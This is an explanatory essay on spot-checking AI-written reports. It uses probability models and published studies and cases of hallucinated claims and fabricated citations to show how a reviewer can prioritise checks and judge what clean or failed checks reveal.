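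There is some evidence that people miss errors of this kind. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and accepted well-written wrong answers. In the last round, the researchers asked about things that didn't exist. Gemini described an "AI & Democracy Summit" held in Brussels in April 2025, listed its outcomes, and cited credible pages on related topics. Such a summit would not surprise most people. The study is small, the evaluators were members of the research team, and the chatbots are now old.

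An error can also make a sentence more believable by simplifying it. Huang and colleagues deliberately altered claims to make them false. One original sentence, about 245 people learning languages with Duolingo, listed grit, motivation and age among the factors associated with better listening scores. The altered version made grit the sole or main cause, which is simpler and no more surprising.

Surprise also depends on what the checker already knows. The transport officer may see nothing odd in a maintenance figure that would startle a bus engineer, and may doubt true facts that every engineer knows. Surprise is still worth using because the officer notices it while reading, so it takes no extra time. But it would be a mistake to treat an unsurprising claim as checked.

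### Numbers

Numbers are attractive to check because they are precise and the officer can often find or recompute them quickly. Software can check them too. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an AI research system that checks each number in its papers against the evidence the writer cited for it, such as a line in an experiment's log. The checker allows small differences and converts units, so 85% matches 0.85 and 1,500 milliseconds matches 1.5 seconds.

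A number can pass a comparison like this and still be misleading, because its meaning depends on the date, the population and the denominator. The study behind the $40,000 saving may date from a year when diesel was unusually expensive. Its buses may also have driven farther than Norvale's. If they each drove 60,000 miles a year, Norvale's drive 35,000, and the saving is proportional to distance, then the saving in Norvale is about $23,300, well below the plan's break-even point.

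The denominator can be harder to notice. Suppose Eastmere planned 10,000 winter trips with its electric buses, moved 2,000 of them to diesel buses on the coldest mornings, and cancelled none of the other 8,000. Eastmere could accurately report no cold-weather cancellations, but Norvale needs to know that the electric buses missed a fifth of their planned trips.

Wu and colleagues describe two similar mismatches in reports by real systems. In a report about removing alcohol from wine, Gemini gave operating temperatures for a machine called a spinning cone column, but cited a study of a different technology, GoLo, which runs under different conditions. Another report was limited to research from before May 2024, but relied on a study of 413 caregivers that it dated only as 2024. The checker found that the study had come out on 27 September. In each case, the evaluator lowered a score for evidence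 or for compliance with the time limit from 4 to 3 out of 5.

Searching only for the figure can be a reasonable use of time. If a two-minute search catches one error in ten, it finds as many errors per minute as a twenty-minute reading that catches all of them. The problem is that the officer may conclude too much when the figure turns up. If the saving had a 20% chance of being wrong before the search, it still has about an 18% chance afterwards, so the careful reading is almost as valuable as before. A better record would be "figure found, context not checked".

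When reading a claim carefully, the officer can try to list the conditions its number depends on. The saving of $40,000 per bus per year is for buses of a certain length, driving a certain distance, at the fuel and electricity prices of a certain year. The claim could be wrong about any condition the officer can't find in the source.

### Claims that are hard to source

Some claims have no citation, or have one that the officer can't open, and a search finds nothing. Such a claim may still be true, because some facts, such as how long Norvale keeps its buses, can't be found online.

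How much a failed search should count depends on how likely a true claim is to leave evidence. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a search would seem to confirm it 5% of the time if it were false. If a search would confirm it half the time when true, finding nothing raises the chance of error to about 32%. If that figure is 90% instead of half, finding nothing raises the chance of error to about 70%. Eastmere's electric buses would probably have appeared in local news, so finding no coverage of them would be worrying, but finding no web page about Norvale's maintenance schedule means very little.

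Automated checkers handle this problem in different ways. Wu and colleagues told their checking model that "Failed acquisition is not contradiction", meaning that a page the model couldn't retrieve doesn't count against the claim, but their own audit found cases where the evaluator had lowered scores because sources were inaccessible. Luo and colleagues' program left Home Depot's average purchase of $89.11 as "unverified" because the documents supplied contained no matching figure. *ScientistOne* automatically deletes any claim that its writer marks as unsourced. That makes sense when the writer ran the experiments itself and should have a record of every result, but in the Norvale report the same rule could delete a true and important fact about the depot.

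The officer can treat an unconfirmed claim as unknown and ask whether the recommendation would still hold if the claim were false. If so, the officer can move on. Otherwise, the claim may be worth a phone call or an email, which often settles local facts that a search can't.

In practice, checkers tend to drift towards claims that are easy to source, because they consider how long a check takes and forget the loss. Checking an easy claim gives a definite answer in a few minutes, while checking a hard one may take an hour and end in "could not confirm". The formula rewards short checks, but it also multiplies by the loss, which is why Eastmere's fleet size comes last in the table despite taking only five minutes to check.

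Some claims are also harder to check than they look. Anyone can confirm in seconds that the emperor Valerian spent his last years as a Persian prisoner. The claim that nobody exceeded the size of Roman ships until the fifteenth century looks just as simple, and when four people in a forecasting tournament searched for it, the results seemed to confirm it. One of them then looked up Chinese ships, which had passed the Roman size about a century before European ships did, but only because they already knew how advanced China was in that period. Searching for the claim was quick but very unlikely to reveal the error, because pages about European history tend to repeat the claim. Searching for possible counterexamples is usually a better test than searching for the sentence itself.

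Checkers can limit drift toward easier claims by writing down the order of claims before starting and setting a time limit for each one. If time runs out, the checker should record "could not confirm" rather than switch to an easier claim. Otherwise the results will cover the claims that were easiest to confirm, and the important ones may go unchecked.

### How professional fact-checkers choose

Journalists who check public claims had to ration their time long before people were reading AI-written reports. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (Liu, Gwizdka and Lease, 2024) lists ten factors from earlier research that can make a claim worth checking. Several correspond to terms in the formula. "Likely false" corresponds to the chance of error. Harm, urgency, spread, public interest and how readily people believe the claim all affect the loss. Whether the claim can be checked, and how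 hard it is to check, affect the detection rate and the time. Another factor is whether somebody has already checked the claim, which saves the work.

The remaining factor, amplification, is the risk that publishing a fact-check draws attention to a falsehood that few people had seen. It hardly applies to an officer who checks a report in private.

Liu and colleagues gave 16 professional fact-checkers, mostly from the United States, India, South Africa and Nepal, a tool that ranked tweets about COVID-19. The fact-checkers used sliders to set how much weight the ranking gave to whether a claim was verifiable, likely false, likely harmful, or of public interest. In a survey beforehand, they had rated all four factors as highly important, with averages between 4.4 and 4.8 out of 5, but their use of the sliders suggested that many had a clearer order of priorities. For eight, the researchers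 saw a full three-level hierarchy, in which a claim had to meet one or two requirements before anything else counted. Six showed part of this pattern and two showed none.

Six participants described starting with claims they could verify, then weighing factors such as harm and public interest. Three participants from India thought harm should come first. One of them said fact-checkers would try to balance a very harmful claim with other relevant opinions even if they couldn't check it directly. That goes beyond fact-checking, but the officer may face a similar choice. A claim about winter safety that can't be verified still needs some response, such as a trial with two buses before the city orders 120.

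These hierarchies work more like the formula, which multiplies the factors, than the researchers' tool, which added up a score for each. Adding can put a harmless claim near the top if it is very likely to be false, whereas multiplying puts it at the bottom because its loss is close to zero, whatever its other scores. Eastmere's fleet size would rank much higher if the scores were added.

The participants found likely falsehood the hardest factor to recognise, rating the ease of identifying such claims at 3.7 out of 5, compared with 4.3 for harmful ones. If professionals struggle to guess which claims are false, the officer should be wary of ordering the checks mainly by what looks wrong. The consequences of an error are usually easier to judge. However, the study had only 16 participants, and false tweets may be easier or harder to recognise than errors in a research report.

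Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, offers a more detailed way to judge harm. He compared 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, to see how those that contributed to real harm differed from similar ones that didn't. His model has three questions, which fact-checkers answer in order. The first is whether someone who believed the claim would misunderstand the situation in an important way. A news report that names the wrong type of plane in an air crash still leaves people with the right idea of what happened, so fact-checkers can stop there. If a report names the wrong winner of an election, people would misunderstand the result, so fact-checkers would go on to the second question.

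The next step in the model is to judge whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm, and whether they have the means and motivation to act on it. The number of believers needed varies widely. Thousands of people believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory about a Washington restaurant, but it took only one of them to attack it. A damaging consumer boycott needs thousands. Cunliffe-Jones also found cases where nobody had to believe the claim, for example when an official process adopted a false number.

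For the Norvale report, the question of how many people believe a claim is easy, because a single transport officer can act on a mistake. The exception for official processes may be more useful. If someone copies the $40,000 saving into the city's budget spreadsheet, it can affect spending for years without anyone deciding to believe it.

Fact-checkers in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tested the model since 2024. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison studied the 2024 trial and found that the model helped focus limited resources on urgent claims. There is little evidence yet that its questions predict harm accurately. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that independent researchers still need to compare the model's predictions with what actually happens, and that it is still difficult to get different people to apply it consistently.

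The losses in the table count only the city's money, so considering harm to passengers can also change the order of the officer's list. If the claim about Eastmere's winter cancellations is wrong, passengers could be left waiting in freezing weather for buses that don't come. If the officer counted that harm as another $1.5 million, the claim would move up to second place, ahead of the twelve-year bus life and behind the one-minute payback sum.

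## How much does a clean spot-check prove?

Suppose the transport officer checks ten of the Norvale report's 280 claims, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. To judge what this clean result proves, the officer needs the predictive value of a pass, which is the probability that a report with a clean result is reliable. Bańka and Chudziak give a formula for it.

### The formula

In the model, a report has n claims and is either reliable or unreliable. A reliable report contains no false or unsupported claims, and an unreliable one contains a fixed number of them, f. The checker picks b different claims at random and recognises every error. The report passes if none of the picked claims is wrong.

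A reliable report therefore always passes. An unreliable report passes only if every pick misses the errors, and q stands for the chance of this. Take a report of 10 claims with 2 errors, and a checker who makes 5 checks. The first pick has an 8 in 10 chance of landing on a correct claim. If it does, 7 of the remaining 9 claims are correct, so the second pick has a 7 in 9 chance. The next three have chances of 6 in 8, 5 in 7 and 4 in 6. Multiplying all five gives a q of about 0.222. In general:

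q = (n − f)/n × (n − f − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − f − b + 1)/(n − b + 1)

The officer also needs a starting estimate, p, of the chance that the report is reliable. Suppose half of all reports like this one are. Out of 1,000 such reports, 500 are reliable and all of those pass. Of the 500 unreliable ones, about 111 pass. So 500 of the 611 reports that pass are reliable, and the predictive value of a pass is about 0.818. For any starting estimate:

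predictive value of a pass = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds. A pass multiplies the odds that the report is reliable by 1/q, which is 4.5 in this example, so even odds become 4.5 to 1. If q were 0.9, a pass would raise the odds by only 11% and barely change the officer's belief.

### Why a pass is worth less in a longer report

The table applies the formula to reports of different lengths. In every row, an unreliable report has 2 errors, the checker makes 5 checks, and the starting estimate is 0.5. The last two columns give the number of checks needed to raise the predictive value to 0.8 or 0.9.

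| Claims in the report | Share checked | Chance that an unreliable report passes | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 0.8 | Checks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.222 | 0.818 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.553 | 0.644 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.763 | 0.567 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 6.3% | 0.878 | 0.532 | 40 | 53 |
| 280 | 1.8% | 0.965 | 0.509 | 140 | 187 |

The predictive value falls because each fraction in the formula for q moves closer to 1 as the report grows. The first fraction, (n − f)/n, equals 1 − f/n, so with 2 errors it is 0.8 for a report of 10 claims and 0.975 for a report of 80. The later fractions also approach 1, so q rises towards 1 and the predictive value falls towards p, the officer's belief before making any checks.

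Padding a report with true, easy claims makes its errors harder to find with random checks. If somebody added a chapter of accurate facts about the history of Norvale's bus depots, the report would contain just as many errors, but ten random checks would be less likely to land on one. The effect is the same whether or not the padding is deliberate.

Bańka and Chudziak also ran simulations. They built artificial reports from claims in FEVEROUS, a dataset of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. Reliable reports contained only supported claims, and unreliable ones contained a set number of claims that the evidence refuted or didn't settle. For each combination of settings, they built 1,000 reports of each type and ran 20 random spot-checks on every report.

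When each unreliable report had 2 errors and 5 claims were checked, going from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of unreliable reports that passed from 0.220 to 0.880. The share of passing reports that were reliable fell from 0.820 to 0.532. The share of all reports that passed rose from 0.610 to 0.940, so someone who watched only the pass rate would have thought the reports were getting better. With 5 errors instead of 2, the share of passing reports that were reliable fell from 0.997 to 0.581. Results were nearly the same on FEVER, a similar collection that uses only text as evidence.

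The simulations were almost certain to match the formula, because the labels settled every check. The claims' content made no difference, and drawing coloured balls from a bag would have given the same numbers. The results confirm that the formula is correct, but they can't show that reports by AI systems behave like the model. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge this, noting that they used benchmark claims and perfect verification, and that real reports may contain correlated errors and claims of unequal importance.

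The most important assumption is that the number of errors stays the same as the report grows. If errors grow in proportion, length lowers the predictive value much less. When Bańka and Chudziak made 20% of the claims wrong at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.819 to 0.761. It would never fall below about 0.753 at any length, because five claims picked at random from a very long report would all be correct about 33% of the time (0.8^5).

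Ordinary AI-written reports are probably closer to this second case. In the study of investment memos described earlier, the systems got a fairly steady share of their claims wrong, and a system that makes mistakes in chapters one to six will presumably make some in chapter seven. So a long report isn't necessarily harder to check than a short one. The problem is worst when a few errors sit among many claims that are almost certainly true, which can happen because the report is padded or because the writer is quite good.

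### How many checks would be enough?

The officer can also choose a predictive value and work out how many checks would achieve it. With 2 errors and even starting odds, a predictive value of 0.8 takes 5 checks in a report of 10 claims and 40 in a report of 80, which is half the claims in both cases. A value of 0.8 requires q, the chance that both errors escape, to be at most 0.25. If the checker examines half the claims, each error has about a 50% chance of escaping, so both escape about a quarter of the time.

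For the Norvale report, half the claims would be 140 checks. At 17 minutes each, the rough pace of the experts in the first section, the officer would need about 40 hours. That depends heavily on the number of errors the officer is trying to rule out:

- If an unreliable report has 28 errors, 13 checks give a predictive value of 0.8.
- If it has 4 errors, the officer needs 82.

The ten checks that the officer can afford give about 0.74 in the first case and 0.54 in the second.

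Whether 0.74 is good enough depends on what the city could gain or lose by relying on the report. If accepting a reliable report gains V and accepting an unreliable one loses L, Bańka and Chudziak show that the officer should accept after a pass only if the predictive value is at least L ÷ (V + L). In the earlier example, the city gains $15.6 million if the report is right about the buses and loses $6 million if the true saving is $25,000 a year, so the threshold is about 0.28. An officer who starts at 0.5 would accept the report without checking anything, so only a failed check could change the decision. If the possible loss were twice the gain, the threshold would be 0.67. Ten clean checks would then be enough to accept the report if an unreliable one would contain 28 errors, but not if it would contain 4.

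That result comes from calling a report unreliable if it contains even one error, and it seems backwards because a report with 4 errors is better than one with 28. The standard is strict for a long document. About two in five of the investment memos failed it, and they averaged only 54 claims each. If a 280-claim report were like five such memos joined together, with errors in one memo unrelated to errors in the next, it would have roughly an 8% chance of containing no errors. If the officer started from that 8% and assumed that an unreliable report has 4 errors, ten clean checks would raise the estimate to about 9%. After a day of checking, the officer would still think the report probably contains an error.

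A more useful question is whether the report has few errors or many. Suppose the officer would tolerate 3 errors in 280 claims but not 28. A report with 3 errors passes ten random checks about 90% of the time, and one with 28 errors about 34% of the time. If both were equally likely at the start, a clean result raises the probability that the report has 3 errors from 0.5 to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.34), or about 0.72. This is evidence that the report has few errors, but the $40,000 saving could still be one of the 3 tolerated errors.

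An officer without a starting estimate can still work out which error rates would make a clean result surprising. If 70 of the 280 claims were wrong, ten random checks would come back clean only about one time in twenty, so ten clean checks are good evidence that fewer than a quarter of the claims are wrong. Thirty clean checks would be equally good evidence that fewer than 25 claims, or 9%, are wrong. The filings contradicted under 2% of the memos' claims, so ordinary spot-checks are much too small to tell a typical good report from an excellent one.

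### Three published reports

We can calculate how many random checks it takes to find errors in three published documents without guessing f, because somebody counted the bad references in each. All three counts concern citations, and it is less certain than headlines suggested that an AI system wrote the documents.

The first is a KPMG report from October 2025 about customer service and AI agents. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, only 5 of its 45 citations accurately cite real sources. Another 28 have altered titles or invented details, and 12 are too vague to match with a source. GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text, so it had an interest in finding AI errors. But it published a verdict on every citation, and The Decoder reports that the Financial Times verified the errors. GPTZero suspects that KPMG used an AI referencing tool, because the mistakes were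 consistent and typical of language models. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), a public record of harms linked to AI, nobody has confirmed which system was involved or how much it contributed.

South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 26 April. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* reports that the news site News24 found at least 6 of the policy's 67 references were fictitious. Some named real journals, whose editors confirmed that they had never published the articles. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives a slightly higher share, at least 10% of the academic references, perhaps because it leaves out other kinds of references. The evidence that AI was involved is again indirect. In WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder*, the responsible minister,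 Solly Malatsi, calls unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation".

The third document comes from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, grew suspicious of two ENISA reports and found that many of the links didn't work. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites Der Spiegel's count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of them. That report is almost certainly *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the agency's yearly survey of cyber threats, because hatr, a journalist who covered the story, wrote that a similar share of its links, about five per cent, were dead. The change log in the corrected version lists edits to the references in December 2025 and January 2026.

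A dead link can mean that a page has moved, but one of ENISA's links looks invented. It was supposed to lead to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group, and the address contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. ENISA blamed human error and admitted using AI for "minor editorial revisions", but didn't say that AI had produced the links. It is the only one of the three publishers known to have acknowledged using AI.

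The table shows how many random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one bad citation, and how often ten random checks would miss them all.

| Document | Citations | Bad citations | Checks for a 95% chance of hitting one | Chance that ten checks come back clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG report | 45 | 40 | 2 | 0% |
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 67 | at least 6 | 26 | at most 36% |
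| ENISA report | 492 | 26 | 53 | 58% |

Looking up one of KPMG's citations would have revealed a problem 89% of the time, and looking up two would almost certainly have revealed one. A reader of the South African policy would have had to look up 26 references, or 39% of the list, to be almost certain of finding one. ENISA's report took more checks but only 11% of the list, because it contained 26 errors, compared with six in the South African policy. The South African figures are upper limits, since News24 found at least six invented references and there may be more.

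One of the German researchers, Christian Dietrich, said that one click would have been enough. One random click would have found a dead link only about one time in nineteen, so he presumably meant one click on each link. ENISA could have done that with a simple program. When a test is this easy to run on every link, there is no reason to sample. The arithmetic of sampling matters only for checks that require a person to read something.

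Some of the real sources in KPMG's report also didn't support the claims that cited them. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, it judged that 12 supported their claims, 7 did in part and 14 did not. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. For example, the report correctly cited an article about the bank UBS and Microsoft's AI platform, but the article didn't describe the AI agents the report was discussing. Hitting at least one of the 14 unsupported claims with 95% confidence would have taken 8 random checks instead of 2, and each check would have meant reading the source.

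When South Africa's communications department first responded to the story, it said that the "technical referencing matters" didn't affect the substance of the policy, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database. Checking the reference list can't settle whether the substance was sound, even if every reference is correct.

These documents became news because their citations were so bad, and they weren't found through random checks, so they can't show how common such errors are. An automated search led GPTZero to the KPMG report, and the researchers in Germany checked ENISA's links because some passages seemed odd.

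### Checkers who miss errors

So far we have assumed that the checker recognises every error they look at. Earlier studies in which people checked AI-written research suggest that this assumption is far too optimistic, and Huang and colleagues measured by how much.

The researchers recruited PhD students in subjects such as control theory, public health and education. Each student had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in their area and wrote six research questions about that area. Three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote reports on these questions. Each student picked one report from each system, choosing those they felt most confident about checking. The researchers then selected 40 claims per report, favouring those that seemed important or likely to be wrong.

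A quarter of the items the students checked were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. The researchers made most of these by altering real sentences from the reports, as with the Duolingo claim described earlier. They introduced errors they had seen AI systems make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualifier. The other tests were true claims with a narrow meaning and a citation the researchers had confirmed. The students knew about the hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

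The checkers were assessing claims in their own speciality, in reports they had chosen, with money at stake. They judged 60.8% of the tests correctly, although they had reported high confidence in their answers. The transport officer probably knows less about battery chemistry than they knew about their subjects.

After a first round without help, the students went through the claims three more times. Each time, they read an AI checking agent's verdict and reasoning, and could change their answer if the agent's evidence was better. The researchers used a stronger agent each round without telling the students, but warned them that both the agents' verdicts and their own earlier answers contained mistakes. Accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

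Huang and colleagues also show how students responded to an agent's verdict, and the proportions match the first of these assisted rounds. On 28% of the tests the agent was right and the student wrong, and the student switched to the right answer in four out of five of these. On another 16% the student was right and the agent wrong, and the student kept the right answer in about five out of six. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the tests, and no student reached the right answer on any of those.

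The gain is large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the agents. The students saw the same claims repeatedly, and no comparison group reviewed them again without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The study was also small, with 143 hidden tests in 15 reports. At three reports per student, that suggests only five students.

The 60.8% also counts true claims that the students judged correctly, so it is not quite a detection rate. Of the 143 tests, 120 were altered to be false and 23 were true. If the students got all 23 true ones right, they caught about 53% of the false ones, and if they got all 23 wrong, about 73%. A detection rate of 60% is therefore reasonable for a careful expert working alone on difficult claims, but too low for a claim such as Eastmere's fleet size, which the officer can settle with one phone call. Accuracy on a set like this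 can be a misleading measure of a checker, because somebody who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%.

To include the detection rate in the formula, the officer has to add up the ways an unreliable report can pass. Suppose a report has 80 claims, 5 of them wrong, and a checker with a 60% detection rate checks 10 at random. The sample contains no errors 50.3% of the time, and the report passes. It contains exactly one error 38.1% of the time, and the checker overlooks it in 40% of those cases, which adds 15.3 percentage points. It contains two errors 10.2% of the time, and the checker overlooks both in 16% of those cases, which adds 1.6 points. Samples with more errors add less than a tenth of a point. The report therefore passes about 67% of the time, up from 50% with a checker who catches every error in the sample.

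If the officer starts with even odds that the report is good, ten clean checks by a perfect checker raise that probability from 50% to 67%. With a realistic checker it rises only to 60%, which is a loss of more than a third of the gain.

The officer can make up for a low detection rate with more checks if the report is long compared with the number of checks. In that case, q depends mainly on the number of checks multiplied by the detection rate. In this example, a checker who catches 60% of errors needs 17 checks to match ten perfect ones. The same product helps to decide how carefully to read. If an hour is enough for 6 careful checks that catch 90% of errors or 12 quick ones that catch 40%, the careful checks are slightly better, at 5.4 against 4.8.

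When a report has very few errors, more checks can't fully make up for the ones the checker misses. If 2 of 80 claims are wrong and the checker detects 60% of the errors they check, a predictive value of 0.8 takes 67 checks instead of the 40 in the table. A value of 0.9 is impossible, because even a checker who went through all 80 claims would miss both errors 16% of the time, which limits the predictive value to about 0.86.

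Checking the same claims again might not help much, because a checker who misunderstood a source once may well misunderstand it again. A different kind of checker is more promising. In Huang and colleagues' figures, the students alone were wrong on about 39% of the tests and the first agent on about 27%. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the tests, close to the roughly 10.7% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. So the students and the agent seem to have made mostly different mistakes. With so few tests, this is only suggestive, and it may not hold for errors caused by a misleading source, which can fool both people and AI systems.

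Checkers can also reject true claims. If the checker in the 80-claim example wrongly rejected 10% of true claims, the predictive value of a pass would fall only from 0.60 to 0.59. But an error-free report would pass all ten checks only about 35% of the time. An officer who checks that many claims should recheck each apparent error before treating the spot-check as a failure.

Claims that the officer can't confirm or refute are harder to count. Bańka and Chudziak count a claim as wrong if the evidence doesn't settle it, which is easy with labelled data. In practice, the officer may find nothing wrong with ten claims but be unable to confirm four of them. Recording this as ten passes overstates the result. With 80 claims and 5 errors, six confirmed claims give a predictive value of 0.60, the same as ten checks by someone who catches 60% of errors. The true figure would probably be lower, because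 a search is less likely to confirm a false claim than a true one.

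## What does one failed check say about the rest of the report?

Suppose the transport officer checks one of the Norvale report's 280 claims at random and finds it wrong. The officer then has to decide how much to distrust the other 279. That depends on how strongly errors cluster, meaning how much they tend to concentrate in some reports, or in some parts of a report, instead of spreading evenly.

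### Why clustering matters

An AI system could get 5% of its claims wrong on average in different ways. If every report has exactly 5% wrong, the failed check changes nothing, because the officer already expected 14 wrong claims and has found one of them. If instead 1 report in 20 is entirely wrong and the other 19 are perfect, the average is still 5%, but one failed check proves that every other claim in the officer's report is wrong too.

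Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians often describe them with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how common each error rate is among reports. Its two numbers work like counts of the wrong and right claims the officer has already seen. Each random check adds 1 to the first number if the claim is wrong and 1 to the second if it is right.

A Beta(1, 19) prior is equivalent to the officer having already checked 20 claims from the report and found 1 wrong. One failed check makes that 2 wrong in 21, so the expected error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. A Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior also has an average of 5%, but it is equivalent to having checked only 2 claims and found a tenth of a claim wrong. One failed check makes that 1.1 wrong in 3, so the expected error rate rises to 37%.

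Beta(0.1, 1.9) describes a familiar situation in which most reports are nearly clean and a few are terrible. About 69% of reports have fewer than 1% of their claims wrong, and about 8.5% have more than 20% wrong. Under Beta(1, 19), those shares are 17% and 1.4%. Most errors under Beta(0.1, 1.9) come from the few terrible reports, so finding an error makes it more likely that the report is one of them.

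The same result follows from a short formula:

expected error rate after one random failure = m + c × (1 − m)

Here m is the average error rate and c measures clustering, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). For Beta(1, 19), c is about 0.05, and for Beta(0.1, 1.9) it is about 0.33. A city that often used the same system could measure the result directly by checking two random claims in every report and, among reports whose first claim failed, counting how often the second failed too. At a 5% error rate, though, the first claim would fail in only about ten of 200 reports.

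Passed checks also affect the estimate. If the officer makes ten random checks and one fails, the expected error rate is 6.7% under a Beta(1, 19) prior and 9.2% under a Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior. The 37% estimate applies only if the officer stopped after one failed check.

### How the officer picked the claim

Suppose that 30% of reports are careless, with 30% of their claims wrong, and the other 70% are careful, with 2% wrong. If the officer checks one random claim in each of 1,000 reports, the check fails in 90 of the 300 careless reports and 14 of the 700 careful ones. So 90 of the 104 failures, or 87%, come from careless reports.

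Now suppose the officer picks a risky claim each time, such as a figure that combines several sources. Careful reports get claims like this wrong 15% of the time, and careless ones 45%. The check fails in 135 careless reports and 105 careful ones, so a report that fails is only 56% likely to be careless. A risky claim is only 3 times as likely to fail in a careless report as in a careful one, compared with 15 times for a random claim, because even good writers get difficult claims wrong.

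The table extends this to ten checks, assuming they are independent. It shows the chance that the report is careless, starting from 30% before any checks.

| Failures in ten checks | Ten random claims | Ten risky claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 24% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% |
| 3 | 99% | 35% |
| 4 | over 99% | 72% |

If one of ten random checks fails, the officer becomes slightly more confident in the report, because a careless report would typically fail about three. If the officer checks risky claims instead, the report is more likely careless than careful only after four failures.

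Hearing that somebody found an error in a report is weak evidence that the report is careless if they don't say how they looked. Checking ten risky claims would turn up at least one error in 80% of careful reports and nearly all careless ones. If the officer hears only that such a check found an error, they should raise their estimate that the report is careless from 30% to about 35%.

### Was the claim really wrong?

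Some failed checks are the checker's own mistakes, and these can be common in automated reference checks. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citations in computing-education research, began with 464 suspicious references, and manual checking confirmed only 30 as invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 citations in AI survey papers that software had failed to verify. Problems reading the reference text explained 78.5% of these failures, and broken links explained another 16.4%. Only 5.1%, about 48 citations, had no close match to any real work.

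False alarms weaken the evidence considerably. If the checker in the example wrongly fails 5% of correct claims, a failed check on a randomly chosen claim makes carelessness about 68% likely instead of 87%. False alarms can also make errors look clustered. The rate of unverified citations varied widely across the survey papers and reached 58.8% in one, but unusual formatting in a single paper could easily produce dozens of false alarms.

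The standard for calling something an error matters just as much. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 clinical notes that three commercial AI products had written from the same set of medical consultations. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and two models tried to refute each important one, with a third to break ties. This process confirmed at least one error in 31.3% of the notes. The researchers then reviewed a sample of the same candidates again with one model, changing only its instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under strict instructions and 79% under lenient ones. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error, depending on the standard.

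A test that 97% of documents fail can't separate good documents from bad ones. If the officer marks "about $350,000" as wrong because the source figure is $348,500, nearly every report will fail, and a failure will be almost no evidence about the other claims.

### Do errors in AI-written documents cluster?

When errors cluster, they affect fewer documents than the same number of errors would if they fell at random. Several published counts make this comparison possible.

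Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about documents on the legal fight over a US TikTok ban. Only 12 of the 40 answers contained a hallucination, but those answers usually contained several. Gemini's faulty answers averaged four each, NotebookLM's three and ChatGPT's 1.5. The percentages in the study imply about 36 hallucinations in total.

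Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, analysed 100 invented references that GPTZero had found in 53 papers when it scanned 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a larger study in *The Lancet*, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers.

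The table compares these counts with what chance would produce, along with the clinical notes and the investment memos described earlier.

| Documents | Number of documents | Errors found | Affected documents if errors fell at random | Affected documents in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment memos | 1,440 | 1,063 | about 750 | 530 to 590 |
| AI clinical notes | 565 | about 265 | about 210 | 177 |
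| Answers about TikTok documents | 40 | about 36 | about 24 | 12 |
| NeurIPS 2025 papers | 4,841 | 100 | about 99 | 53 |
| Biomedical papers | about 2.5 million | 4,046 | about 4,040 | 2,810 |

Errors cluster in every row, but to different degrees. The memos are probably the best guide to the Norvale report, because AI systems wrote all of them and the sample is large. If the memos' error rates follow a Beta distribution, one failed check on a randomly chosen claim raises a memo's expected error rate from 1.4% to roughly 3% or 4%, which would still leave at least 96% of its claims uncontradicted.

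The result for clinical notes depends on how the researchers count repeated errors. The count of 265 comes from an AI model that grouped findings if one correction would fix them all. Grouping by similar wording gives 352 to 529 errors. If errors fell at random, that many would have affected 260 to 340 notes, compared with 210 for the lower count, so the clustering is much stronger when errors are grouped by wording.

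Errors clustered strongly in the TikTok answers, but the study is small, covers one topic and relied on one person to label the errors. Some of the clustering came from the questions. The most specific question, which asked for details from two particular documents, caused hallucinations in both ChatGPT and Gemini no matter how many documents the researchers supplied.

Invented references cluster most clearly. Ansari found that 49 of the 53 affected papers had one or two each, and the other four had between 4 and 13. From those figures, if you picked one of the 100 invented references at random, the chance that the same paper contained another was between 59% and 77%. If the references had been spread randomly across papers, it would have been about 2%.

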